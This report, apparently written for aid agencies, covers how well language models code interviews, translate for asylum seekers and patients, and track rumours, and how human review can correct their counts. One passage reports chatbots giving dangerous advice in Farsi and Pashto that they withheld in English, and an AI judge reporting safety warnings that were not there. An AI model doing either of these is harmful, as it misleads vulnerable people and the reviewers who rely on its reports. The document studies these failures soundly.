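Indirect speech is not the only kind of implicit meaning that models have trouble with. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 excerpts in which ethnographers describe rituals from 73 cultures. The main dataset had 115 features to code. DeepSeek V3.1 had the best average F1, at 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39. The better models scored above 0.60 on features an ethnographer would normally name outright, such as a funeral or dancing, but scores fell below 0.30 on features a coder has to infer, such as psychological discomfort.

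A smaller dataset covered six kinds of acting in unison, such as marching or singing together. Two people coded each ritual independently. They agreed on 89% of decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57. The best model reached an F1 of 0.54.

People and models made opposite mistakes on these six features. Compared with the version they agreed on after discussion, the human coders wrongly marked a feature as present only 4% of the time but missed 51% of the features that were there. Most models marked features as present too often, and the tiny Llama 3.2 did so in more than 98% of the cases where the feature was absent. Switching from human to AI coding could therefore make a concern appear to surge when only the coder has changed. Having several models vote would not easily fix this, because the models agreed with one another even less than people did,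 with an average kappa of 0.23.

Goodall and colleagues gave the models definitions but no codebook with worked examples. Such a codebook might have raised the models' scores. A single expert coded almost all of the main dataset, so some of the model answers counted as errors there may be defensible readings.

The same divide appears in humanitarian data, according to *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026). Vinck and Pham co-founded KoboToolbox, a data collection tool for the aid sector. In their ongoing evaluation, models handle needs that people state directly, such as hunger or shelter, reasonably well. They do worse when culture, fear or stigma shapes what people say, as it often does with discrimination and physical safety. The short commentary gives no error rates, so the size of the difference is unknown. But if a model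 used in a needs assessment counts hunger accurately and misses half of the fear, the results will favour food over protection in every community, and most of all where people have reason to be careful about what they say. Vinck and Pham want people who know the context to systematically review coding on these subjects.

### Where models match human coders

Models do well on other coding tasks. Hudde and Taflinger gave their codebook to two master's students and eight models, then compared their coding with the codes the researchers had agreed on. The students reached kappas of 0.65 and 0.66. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72, for about $1.70 for all 1,419 answers. GPT-5.2 also beat the students, but the smallest models did worse than the students. Adding 200 hand-coded answers to the prompt improved almost every model, especially on answers the human coders had disagreed about.

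Hudde and Taflinger then tested whether the choice of coder changed a finding. The same respondents had rated fictional dating profiles, and those who wrote that they were unwilling to date across party lines reacted badly to profiles from the other party. The estimated reaction was almost the same whether researchers, students or models had coded their written answers.

Models have also done fairly well outside English. Singh and Kumar, in *AI in qualitative research*, had several models sort more than 4,000 Swahili job descriptions from a Tanzanian phone survey into 21 occupations. The models matched human coders on 80–87% of them. A small classifier trained for Swahili reached 89.3%, which fits the advice from Cox's Bazar. Errors tended to come from answers such as "selling chickens", which could be farming or retail.

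Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both the ritual test and the dating test, so better models can't be the whole explanation for these results. It had an F1 of 0.39 on the rituals and a kappa of 0.71 on the dating answers. These are different measures, but it clearly beat the students in the dating test, while Goodall and colleagues judged every model they tried too unreliable to work unsupervised. The tasks explain much of the contrast. The dating answers averaged 15 words and responded to a direct question about willingness, and a job description usually names the job. Half of the ritual texts, however, ran to more than 650 words, and their writers were not answering the coder's question. Hudde and Taflinger's instructions also included plenty of examples.

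Aid agencies have both kinds of material. A current model can code many answers to "What do you need most?" about as well as a trained assistant. An hour-long interview about why a family left home is much more like the ritual texts. Even for the easier material, the favourable studies leave a gap. Hudde and Taflinger reported accuracy by category and by how ambiguous the answer was, but not by who wrote it.

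### Correcting the count

An agency can often correct a biased count without coding everything by hand. In the invented example, people who understand the indirect speakers code a random 200 of those speakers' 1,000 responses. They will typically find 30 concerns that the model missed and 7 that it flagged wrongly. The human rate in the sample is therefore higher than the model's by (30 − 7) / 200, or 11.5 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 18.5% gives the true rate of 30%.

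Because the 200 responses are a sample, the corrected figure will vary from one sample to another. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is about 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 human codes alone. (Both figures fall by about a tenth if one allows for the sample being a fifth of the whole group.) The model has therefore added little. Coders working without it would need about 245 responses to reach the same precision, so it has saved them 45. A model as good as the one for the direct speakers would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points, equivalent to about 650 human codes. But if the false positive rate for the indirect speakers were 15%, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 3.6 points, and the agency would do better to ignore the model.

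Simply replacing the model's labels with human ones wherever they exist leaves most of the bias in place, a risk that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out. Here it would give 20.8%, because the errors in the other 800 labels remain.

The proper correction has two main versions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate valid margins of error without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method to handle poor models by giving the model's labels a weight, where 0 ignores them and 1 applies the full correction described above. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error from 2.9 to 2.7 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the model is biased.

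*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, which applies the same idea to statistical analyses such as regressions. The method requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of going to a human coder. Coders can sample one community more heavily than another if they record each document's chance of selection. But if they check only the responses that the model flagged as safety concerns, the concerns it missed have no chance of selection, and no calculation can recover them.

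Singh and Kumar propose having people review the answers a model marks as uncertain, but this has a similar weakness. When Goodall and colleagues ran models ten times on the same excerpt, labels that appeared in more than nine runs out of ten were still wrong 19% of the time.

Both communities need a human-coded sample because nobody knows beforehand where the model fails. With 200 coded responses from each, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 3.4 points. That is precise enough to show that the 12-point gap is false, but a team could easily miss a real gap of 5 points. There is also no general formula for when the correction beats coding more responses by hand, according to *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025). A team has to code some responses before it can judge whether the model is worth including.

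All of this assumes the human codes are correct. If the coders also miss half of the indirect speakers' concerns and raise as many false alarms as the model, the average difference between their codes and the model's will be zero, and the "corrected" rate will still be 18.5%. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. For an aid agency, the accuracy of the corrected rate depends heavily on whether the people it hires to code the 200 responses would recognise "we don't fetch water after four now" as a statement about fear.

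## When is machine translation safe to use with refugees and patients?

Machine translation is safest in conversation, where a confused listener can ask again, and most dangerous in documents that someone will rely on later without being able to read the original. A caseworker who doubts a summary can check it against the transcript, but a caseworker who doesn't read Pashto can't check a translated statement against the original. Likewise, a doctor who doesn't read Somali can't check the Somali translation of the instructions she gives a patient.

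In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum by reading four short Spanish messages with English translations and choosing which of two pictures matched each message. Two of the translations contained an error. One turned a message about stepping on letters and signs into an instruction to write them, so it seemed to describe a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

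Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed changes of meaning, and those who knew none noticed neither. Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish and 36 knew it well, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Many people relied on a faulty translation because they couldn't judge it, even if they didn't assume it was right. Just warning staff that machine translation makes mistakes would still leave them unable to judge a translation. The museum told visitors after each answer whether they had chosen correctly, and being misled prompted some to reconsider using the tool, but a caseworker may never learn that a translation was wrong.

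### How a translation goes wrong

English accounts for over 55% of internet content and the next most common language for only 5%, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*. Because models have fewer examples of Pashto or Kurdish to learn from, their translations are more often guesses. These guesses tend to follow English patterns and easily lose distinctions that English doesn't make.

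Small translation errors add up. In an invented example, an Afghan man says in Dari, "My mother's brother, a sergeant, hid me until the tenth of Asad, and I left alone." The English version reads, "My uncle, an officer, hid us with Asad until the tenth, and we left on our own."

Dari has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, but English uses "uncle" for both. If an applicant mentions one and later the other, an asylum officer may think they are the same man and that the applicant has changed his story. If a translation turns a sergeant into an army officer, his rank won't match military records. Asad is a man's name and also the Afghan month that begins in late July, so a translation can mistake a date for a person. Dari speakers often leave out the pronoun and rely on the verb ending, so one letter can separate *raftam* ("I went") from *raftem* ("we went").

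Translators report the same kinds of mistake. In Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), Muhammed Yaseen, who works on Afghan languages, says the tools he tested could not translate some Dari words for relatives or some military ranks. The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* mentions names translated as months, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns.

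Translating idioms literally can create false evidence. A Dari speaker who says "my liver turned to blood" is describing grief, but an officer reading the translation may look for a medical report. Dialects cause problems before the translation starts, because "Kurdish" on a language menu may mean Kurmanji, usually written in the Latin alphabet, when the reader needs Sorani, which is written in a form of the Arabic alphabet.

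Some translation errors are easy to spot. *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (Wang, 2025) describes a Chinese university's poster that welcomed new and existing teachers and students to a dining hall. ChatGPT grouped the characters wrongly and translated the poster as inviting new teachers to dine "before they pass away". Nobody would act on that, but a reader would have no reason to question a plausible error such as "we left on our own".

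### The Afghan asylum case

Rest of World reports that a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan told US officials in interviews that she had been alone during a particular event. Her written application seemed to mention other people, and a judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the woman's statement.

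The evidence for this case comes from a named translator who read the papers. Rest of World doesn't quote the judgment, identify the tool or report whether the woman eventually won asylum, so we know the judge's reasoning only second-hand. The account is still credible, because asylum officers and judges routinely look for contradictions and the tool had produced one.

How often this happens is much less certain. Yaseen told Rest of World that if agencies relied on machines, he would expect at least 40% of decisions on Afghan refugees' applications to be wrong. In The Star's report, the group's founder, Ariel Koren, gave a different version, saying one of its translators had estimated that machine translation caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Neither figure is a measured error rate. Yaseen's is a prediction about decisions, while Koren's covers problems of any kind,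 including ones that may not have changed the result. People also tend to bring translators cases that have already gone wrong, and an organisation that provides human translators has an interest in a high figure.

The Star also reports on Carlos, a Brazilian asylum seeker who couldn't read and filled in his papers in US detention by speaking into a translation app. He couldn't check the form before it went to the court. It had the wrong city and state, and some of its sentences were reversed, even though Portuguese is a well-resourced language with plenty of text online. His translator, Samara Zuza, believes the errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get released, but this is her inference.

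Governments have sometimes encouraged this kind of use. Wang cites a 2023 report that the Home Office sent refugees a questionnaire of more than 50 questions that they had to complete in English, and recommended online translation tools to those who had difficulty. The refugees had 20 working days to return it, after which the Home Office could treat their claims as withdrawn.

### Results by language

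In 2025 Respond Crisis Translation and Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies AI and human rights, tested how AI models answer questions refugees ask about healthcare, asylum procedures, school enrolment and digital surveillance. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations, comparing answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish with the models' answers in English. The study tested chatbots rather than translation, but both depend on how well a model writes the language.

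All three models gave less accurate and less useful answers in the other languages than in English, and the gaps in accuracy were widest for Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Some Kurdish answers were nonsense, while other answers were readable but dangerous. One Farsi answer, for example, advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. When an undocumented person reported chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, every non-English run gave a list of herbal remedies, whereas in English Gemini sometimes withheld the list and advised seeing a professional. A reviewer who checked only the English answers would not have known that this safeguard was missing in the other languages.

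Newer models may have narrowed the gaps, but an agency whose new model writes excellent English can't assume that they have closed for Pashto.

Studies of discharge instructions, the written advice patients take home from hospital, measure translation quality directly, and the results in Spanish are good. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions to be accurate. But even if none of the 100 had contained a harmful error, the true rate of harmful errors could still be about 3%.

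*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI translations of 148 sections from 34 sets of instructions with professional translations that a hospital had given to families. The AI translations into Spanish were "noninferior" on some measures, meaning that any shortfall was within a margin the researchers considered acceptable, but those into Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali were consistently inferior. The comparison is realistic because the professional translations were done under everyday conditions, rather than being ideal versions prepared for research.

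For *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), emergency doctors wrote instructions on four topics. ChatGPT-4 translated them into three languages without harmful errors and did better than Google Translate in Albanian. This is encouraging for a language with relatively little text online, but four topics are too few to find rare errors.

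Accuracy per sentence can make a translation tool seem safer than it is. The review *Beyond translation* cites a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. If a tool got exactly 90% right and its errors fell independently, a ten-sentence sheet would have a 65% chance of containing at least one error. In Russian, the study found accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets.

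### What each check can miss

The most complete check is for a qualified translator to compare the translation with the original, sentence by sentence. This can expose a changed pronoun or a missing warning, but a translator who reads only the translation will catch little besides awkward phrases. Comparing the texts also can't correct errors in the original, such as a "not" missing from a voice transcript. And a translator from Kabul may not know a word used in a village near Kandahar.

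In post-editing, a translator corrects the machine's draft instead of starting from scratch. This usually saves time, but a fluent draft can steer the translator towards the machine's reading of an ambiguous sentence. To see what editing adds, a hospital needs to compare the raw draft, the edited draft and a professional translation of the same text. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in six languages, including Arabic and Somali. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers all rated the translations. Including caregivers is sensible because they have to follow the instructions at home.

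A glossary is a list of approved translations for terms such as military ranks, medicines and local names. It helps most with words that come up every week. It won't show that the tool has changed "I" to "we", and it can introduce an error if the tool applies an entry mechanically, for example by translating "Asad" as a month when it is someone's name.

Back-translation, in which a tool translates the output back into the original language, lets the writer look for changes, but it can hide errors. Suppose a doctor writes "your uncle", meaning the patient's mother's brother, and the Dari version uses the word for a father's brother. The back-translation will still read "your uncle". Back-translation can also garble a good translation and raise a false alarm, which is more likely in languages the tool handles badly.

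Automatic quality estimates come from a model that scores a translation without a human version for comparison. They take little enough computing to run on every sentence. But developers mostly train these models to predict overall quality, so a translation that gets one dose wrong may still score well if the rest is excellent. Taraaz and Respond Crisis Translation found related weaknesses when they used a Gemini-based judge on the refugees' questions. The linguists flagged problems of tone and empathy in 241 cases, compared with 159 for the judge. The judge never answered "unsure", and several times it reported a safety warning that the answer didn't contain.

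Questions can also test whether a translation keeps the original meaning. *AskQE* (2025) describes software that writes questions about the original, such as how long a patient should isolate, and answers them from both the original and a back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. The software misses errors in anything it doesn't ask about, and errors that don't show up in the back-translation. Staff can also ask the reader to explain what they will do next. This shows whether the reader understood the message, but if the same tool translates the reply, a wrong answer may come from a second translation error.

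### Do the checks help people decide?

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two of these checks on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors read 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. The researchers had deliberately included many error-prone sentences, and bilingual doctors had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

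Mehandru and colleagues had doctors make decisions first without help and then with one of two aids. In the second round, 35 doctors saw back-translations and 30 saw a quality estimate in words, such as a statement that the meaning was consistent with the source. Right answers added points and wrong ones subtracted them, with more points at stake when the doctor was more confident. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

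Back-translation was nevertheless much better at exposing dangerous errors. With it, 94% of doctors made the right decision about a faulty translation of instructions for two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those who had the quality estimate. For a sentence about draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. Of nine translations that posed moderate to life-threatening risks, two got the most reassuring quality label. The quality estimates scored better overall because doctors using them accepted good translations with more justified confidence.

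The better check therefore depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Withholding a good translation may mean a delay or an extra call to an interpreter, while giving a patient a translation with the wrong dose could kill them. For medicines, the results favour back-translation despite its lower score. But even with back-translation, only 31% of doctors decided correctly on the sentence telling patients to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, compared with 23% of those with quality estimates.

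Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested more kinds of help in a later experiment, *Should I Share this Translation?* They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, first unaided and then with one type of help. Half the translations were faulty, so guessing would have been right half the time.

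| Help shown | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Table of questions with answers from both versions | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Every aid except the highlights improved decisions significantly. The highlights marked words in a language the participants couldn't read, so their failure isn't surprising. The written explanations are more worrying, because participants found them as helpful as the question tables but more often abandoned a correct decision after reading them. The difference between question tables and back-translation could be due to chance.

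Even with the best help, people made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time, and they were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The task was also somewhat easier than in real life, because Ki and colleagues chose examples on which bilingual annotators largely agreed. The errors were artificial, though the team designed some to have serious consequences.

Both experiments tested people who could read the original but not the translation. An asylum officer with an English version of a Pashto statement can read the translation but not the original. Translating it back into Pashto gives the officer a second text they can't read, and Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation doesn't suit such readers. But the applicant could read or hear the back-translation before signing the statement. A woman who knew she had been alone might then have noticed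 the "we" immediately.

### The US rule on critical text

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing regulation requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. In these cases, the law doesn't leave the decision to a doctor with a back-translation. Instructions for taking two antibiotics would seem to meet all three conditions.

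The health department, HHS, justified the requirement by citing studies with error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The rule does not distinguish between languages, but the recent Spanish results weaken HHS's argument for Spanish, while the results for Somali and Vietnamese support it.

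In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi voided provisions of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, but it left the review requirement in place. HHS announced on 1 June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections the ruling didn't affect, including those based on national origin, and its official notice says the regulation's other provisions "remain in force" (HHS, 2026). eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* shows that the review requirement was still in the text on 20 July 2026.

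Enforcement may still weaken. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under Title VI, an older civil rights law. HHS will no longer find discrimination under it merely because a policy harms one group more than another. That could make poor language services harder to challenge in general. But the duty to have critical translations reviewed is a specific instruction and, as worded, doesn't depend on proof of unequal effects.

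The regulation requires review but doesn't state that the translator must finish before the patient receives the text. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* reports that HHS, in a letter to health organisations, asked for review "as soon as practicable". A patient who leaves at midnight with an unreviewed sheet may have taken several doses before a translator checks it. The letter is stricter about who can translate, since an employee's own claim to speak the language isn't enough. The rule covers only health programmes, so it would not have helped the Afghan woman in court.

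### When the alternative is no translation

Supporters of machine translation fairly argue that many people would otherwise get no translation at all. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) notes that many emergency departments still find it difficult to provide written translations at short notice. Requests for Afghan languages quadrupled in 2022 at Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteer translators. Staff are already using machine translation to fill the gap. Wang cites a survey of 2,520 British public service professionals in which at least a third had used it at work, and 72% said their workplace training had never mentioned it.

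Human interpreting services fail too. Wang also cites a BBC investigation that found interpreting problems contributed to the deaths or serious brain injuries of at least 80 babies in England between 2018 and 2022. A hospital that bans translation apps without providing interpreters could make such cases more common.

But a bad translation can be worse than none. A patient given fluent but wrong instructions in Somali has no reason to question them, whereas they might have asked a relative to explain instructions in English. The doctor may also feel that the job is done, as illustrated by the British inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died after prolonged exposure to mould in his home. His doctor had used Google Translate to tell the family to go to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. Wang doesn't report that the translation was wrong, but the coroner found that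 the family should have had clear instructions through an appropriate translator.

The case for using machine translation is strongest when waiting for a translator is dangerous. It is weak for an asylum statement, which an agency can usually delay by a few days, and weaker still when the agency requires English but won't pay for a translator. The decision should depend on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could correct it in time.

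| Use | If the translation is wrong | Chance to correct it | Reasonable practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, directions, offering water | Brief confusion | Immediate | Machine translation alone |
| Deciding which messages to read first | An urgent message waits | Good if staff can contact the sender | Machine translation to set the order; someone who knows the language reads urgent messages and a sample of the rest |
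| Emergency questions before an interpreter arrives | Wrong treatment | Fair if both people confirm key facts | Short sentences by machine; an interpreter repeats the important questions |
| Medicine and discharge instructions | Injury at home | Poor once the patient leaves | A qualified translator compares both texts before the patient relies on them |
| Consent forms, asylum statements, evidence | Loss of rights, refusal, deportation | Poor once the text is on file | A qualified translator works from the original; the person hears it in their own language before signing |

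None of the experiments tested the practices for emergencies and message sorting, so those practices rest on judgement. Conversation helps only if people feel able to object. A frightened refugee facing an official may nod at a sentence that makes no sense, so asking "Who was with you?" is better than asking "Is that correct?"

Many asylum files already contain machine translations, and retranslating them all would take years. A faster safeguard is to have a qualified translator check the original wording whenever a contradiction between two translated accounts might count against the applicant. In the Afghan woman's case, the translator would have needed to check a few sentences.

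## Can AI show whether a rumour is spreading?

AI can find examples of a rumour among far more posts than a team could read, but the raw number of posts it flags is poor evidence that the rumour is spreading. That number may rise because people posted more about everything that week, because the agency switched to a new model, or because people began to mock the rumour. Someone who reads a few hundred flagged posts each week can rule out many of these explanations.

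Social listening means collecting and analysing what people say online, on radio or in community feedback to identify concerns and rumours. According to a toolkit from UK-PHRST (2024), a British team that helps respond to disease outbreaks, responders track opinion to find misinformation, get feedback on their own work and trace disease that may be spreading undetected. A rumour can therefore be true and may be the first warning of an outbreak.

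### From posts to a trend

Suppose an aid agency hears a rumour that the chlorine tablets it puts in wells make women infertile. This example is invented, but the steps for tracking the rumour are the usual ones.

| Step | What a person decides | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Whose voices the count should cover | Whoever is easiest to collect stands in for the whole community |
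| Collecting | Which search words, spellings and languages to use | Posts about "the white medicine" never enter the data |
| Filtering | What is irrelevant | Adverts for swimming-pool chlorine inflate the count |
| Classifying | Whether a post repeats, doubts or corrects the rumour | The agency's own denials count as rumour |
| Grouping posts into narratives | Whether "the tablets cause infertility" and "they want fewer of us" are one story | One rumour looks like several small ones, or a complaint about taste vanishes into a conspiracy theory |
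| Counting over time | What to compare the count with, and how to allow for errors | A busy week looks like a spreading rumour |
| Interpreting | Why the count changed and whether people are acting on the rumour | The agency worries about a joke and overlooks women who have stopped using the wells |
| Responding | Whether to answer, who should do it, and whether the rumour is partly right | A public denial tells thousands of people about a rumour they had never heard |

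### Who the count leaves out

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) built a social listening system called EARS. *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* (White, Gombert and colleagues, 2023) reports that EARS collected about 215 million public posts from 30 countries between December 2020 and February 2022. About 93% came from Twitter, now X. In Mexico, organisations posted more than either men or women did. EARS also ignored retweets so that viral posts wouldn't drown out other opinions, but this discarded much of the evidence that a rumour is spreading.

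In Uganda's 2014 census, 55% of households relied mainly on radio for information and 7% on the internet, so online posts would have been a poor guide to the country. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation lab, recorded radio stations in Kampala and Gulu instead. *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017) describes software that turned the speech into text and searched it for keywords. The software recognised about half the words in Luganda and 60% in Acholi, and did worse on phone-ins, where the public speaks. Men took part in talk shows much more often than women, the cost of a call could deter the poorest, and fear or stigma kept some subjects off the air.

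Other projects ask people directly. Mercy Corps' *Gaskiya COVID-19 Rumour Tracker* gathered rumours in Borno State, Nigeria, by text message and automated voice call. IFRC's *Truth, trust and resilience in the humanitarian sector* (2026), a chapter in the Red Cross federation's annual disasters report, expects harmful information to spread increasingly in closed and encrypted spaces such as WhatsApp. If a rumour moves from a public page to private groups, a system that reads only public posts will show it declining, so offline channels may become more important even where most people have internet access.

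The choice of search words can add more uncertainty to an estimate of how common misinformation is than labelling mistakes do. For *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) had professional fact-checkers label nearly 12,000 posts from six platforms in French, Polish, Slovak and Spanish. Of the relevant Slovak posts, 7.6% contained misinformation. Sampling error alone gave a range of 6.5% to 8.8%, but allowing for the choice of keywords widened it to 4.5% to 16.7%. Allowing for the fact-checkers' mistakes changed the width far less. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the keyword effect by resampling the words they already had, so the wider range still doesn't cover slang they hadn't searched for.

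### Is the post spreading the rumour?

Posts can show whether a claim is circulating, but not whether it is false. To check whether it is false, the agency needs to know what is in the tablets and what local clinics have recorded. A language model can compare a claim with published information, but that is little help when the claim is about something that happened last night in one village.

In August 2016, the radio project picked up talk of cholera in refugee settlements in northern Uganda two days before the government announced an outbreak. A system that checked rumours against official statements would have found no support for this one during those two days, when it was most useful. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave their fact-checkers an "unverifiable" label for posts they couldn't judge either way, and a "borderline" one for posts that contribute to a misleading story without stating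 an outright falsehood. Without such options, a reviewer has to mark an unconfirmed report as true or false.

Classifying posts is hard because the rumour shares most of its words with other kinds of post:

- "The tablets make women infertile."
- "My neighbour says the tablets make women infertile."
- "Do the tablets make women infertile?"
- "The tablets do not make women infertile."
- "The tablets make women infertile and goats fly."

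Only the first plainly asserts the rumour. The second may be passing it on or just reporting it, the third is a question that deserves an answer, the fourth is a correction and the fifth is probably a joke. If the system counts all five, it will show a surge in the rumour when an agency publishes a hundred denials.

Software has particular trouble with jokes. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a misinformation detector, explains that satire has the same emotional language, villains and untestable claims as misinformation. The detector can mark a text as uncertain but can't tell whether it is satire or misinformation. The instructions to the model in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) instead list a joke as a sign of misinformation if someone might take it for fact. Both approaches are defensible, but they would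 give different counts for the same posts. Software can also misread questions. In a case that *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) examines, the system judged a false rumour about a plane's last distress call to be true, partly because it misread posts that were asking about the rumour.

People also find these distinctions hard. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026), two cancer specialists labelled 400 Reddit posts. They agreed well on whether a post contained misinformation (kappa 0.85), but only moderately on whether its writer accepted, questioned or rejected the claim (0.49). An agency's codebook therefore needs to cover these responses. The agency should also count each one separately, because a rise in questions means that people need an explanation, while a rise in acceptance may mean that the explanation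 has failed.

### A 35% rise that never happened

Suppose the agency collects 100,000 posts in a week, 1,000 of which carry the rumour. Its system has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The following week the rumour is no more common, but an election brings the total to 150,000 posts.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Posts carrying the rumour | 1,000 | 1,000 |
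| Rumour posts the system flags | 900 | 900 |
| Other posts it flags | 1,980 | 2,980 |
| Total flagged | 2,880 | 3,880 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 23% |

The number of flagged posts rises by 35% in the second week, and all the extra flags are wrong. Even a false positive rate of 2% produces many wrong flags when it applies to 99,000 posts in the first week and 149,000 in the second. EARS issued an alert when the posts in a category exceeded the average of the previous four weeks by at least 15%. Under that rule, the second week would trigger an alert if the four weeks before it had all been like the first week.

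Dividing by the total number of posts helps, but not enough. The flagged share falls from 2.88% to 2.59%, a drop of a tenth, while the rumour's true share has fallen by a third. A standard formula corrects for both kinds of error:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This gives 1% for the first week and 0.67% for the second, or 1,000 posts in each week. But the formula needs a very precise false positive rate. If reviewers check 1,000 ordinary posts and find that the system wrongly flagged 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3%. The corrected count for the first week could then be from zero to about 2,000.

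Reading a random 200 of the flagged posts each week works better here. Reviewers would typically find about 62 genuine posts in the first week's sample and 46 in the second's, and scaling these up to all the flagged posts gives about 900 genuine posts in each week. The standard error is roughly 100 posts, so the check could detect a real rise of 50% but not one of 10%. Reviewers also need to read some unflagged posts, because if people start using a new nickname for the tablets, recall will drop and the rumour will seem to fade.

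Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has a similar problem when it measures how often users see forbidden content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views are of such content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. When an alert signals a sudden rise, staff therefore rerun the model on the same items and send those that most affect the result to experts before accepting the rise. The system has run daily for over a year, but Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential, so outsiders can't check how many of its alerts were real.

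Human checks can greatly change an AI model's count. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model marked 17.3% of 2,977 British police incident logs as containing possible but uncertain signs that someone was vulnerable. The figure fell to 5.7% after researchers corrected for errors that human reviewers found.

Better models and statistics reduce the amount of human checking needed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines labels from three recent models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with a limited number of human labels. Its method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines to within a range ten percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and a range that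 wide is too imprecise to measure a rumour found in 1% of posts.

### Other false trends

Changing models can create an apparent trend even when the posts stay the same. Pessianzadeh and colleagues tested 21 models, chose two with similar accuracy and ran both on about 134,000 Reddit posts about cancer. One flagged 2,933 posts and the other 3,680, with only 1,730 flagged by both. A team that switched from the first model to the second would report a 25% rise from the same posts. This difference was hard to predict from the accuracy scores, probably because the test posts came from groups on which several other models had already agreed, so they were clearer than most.

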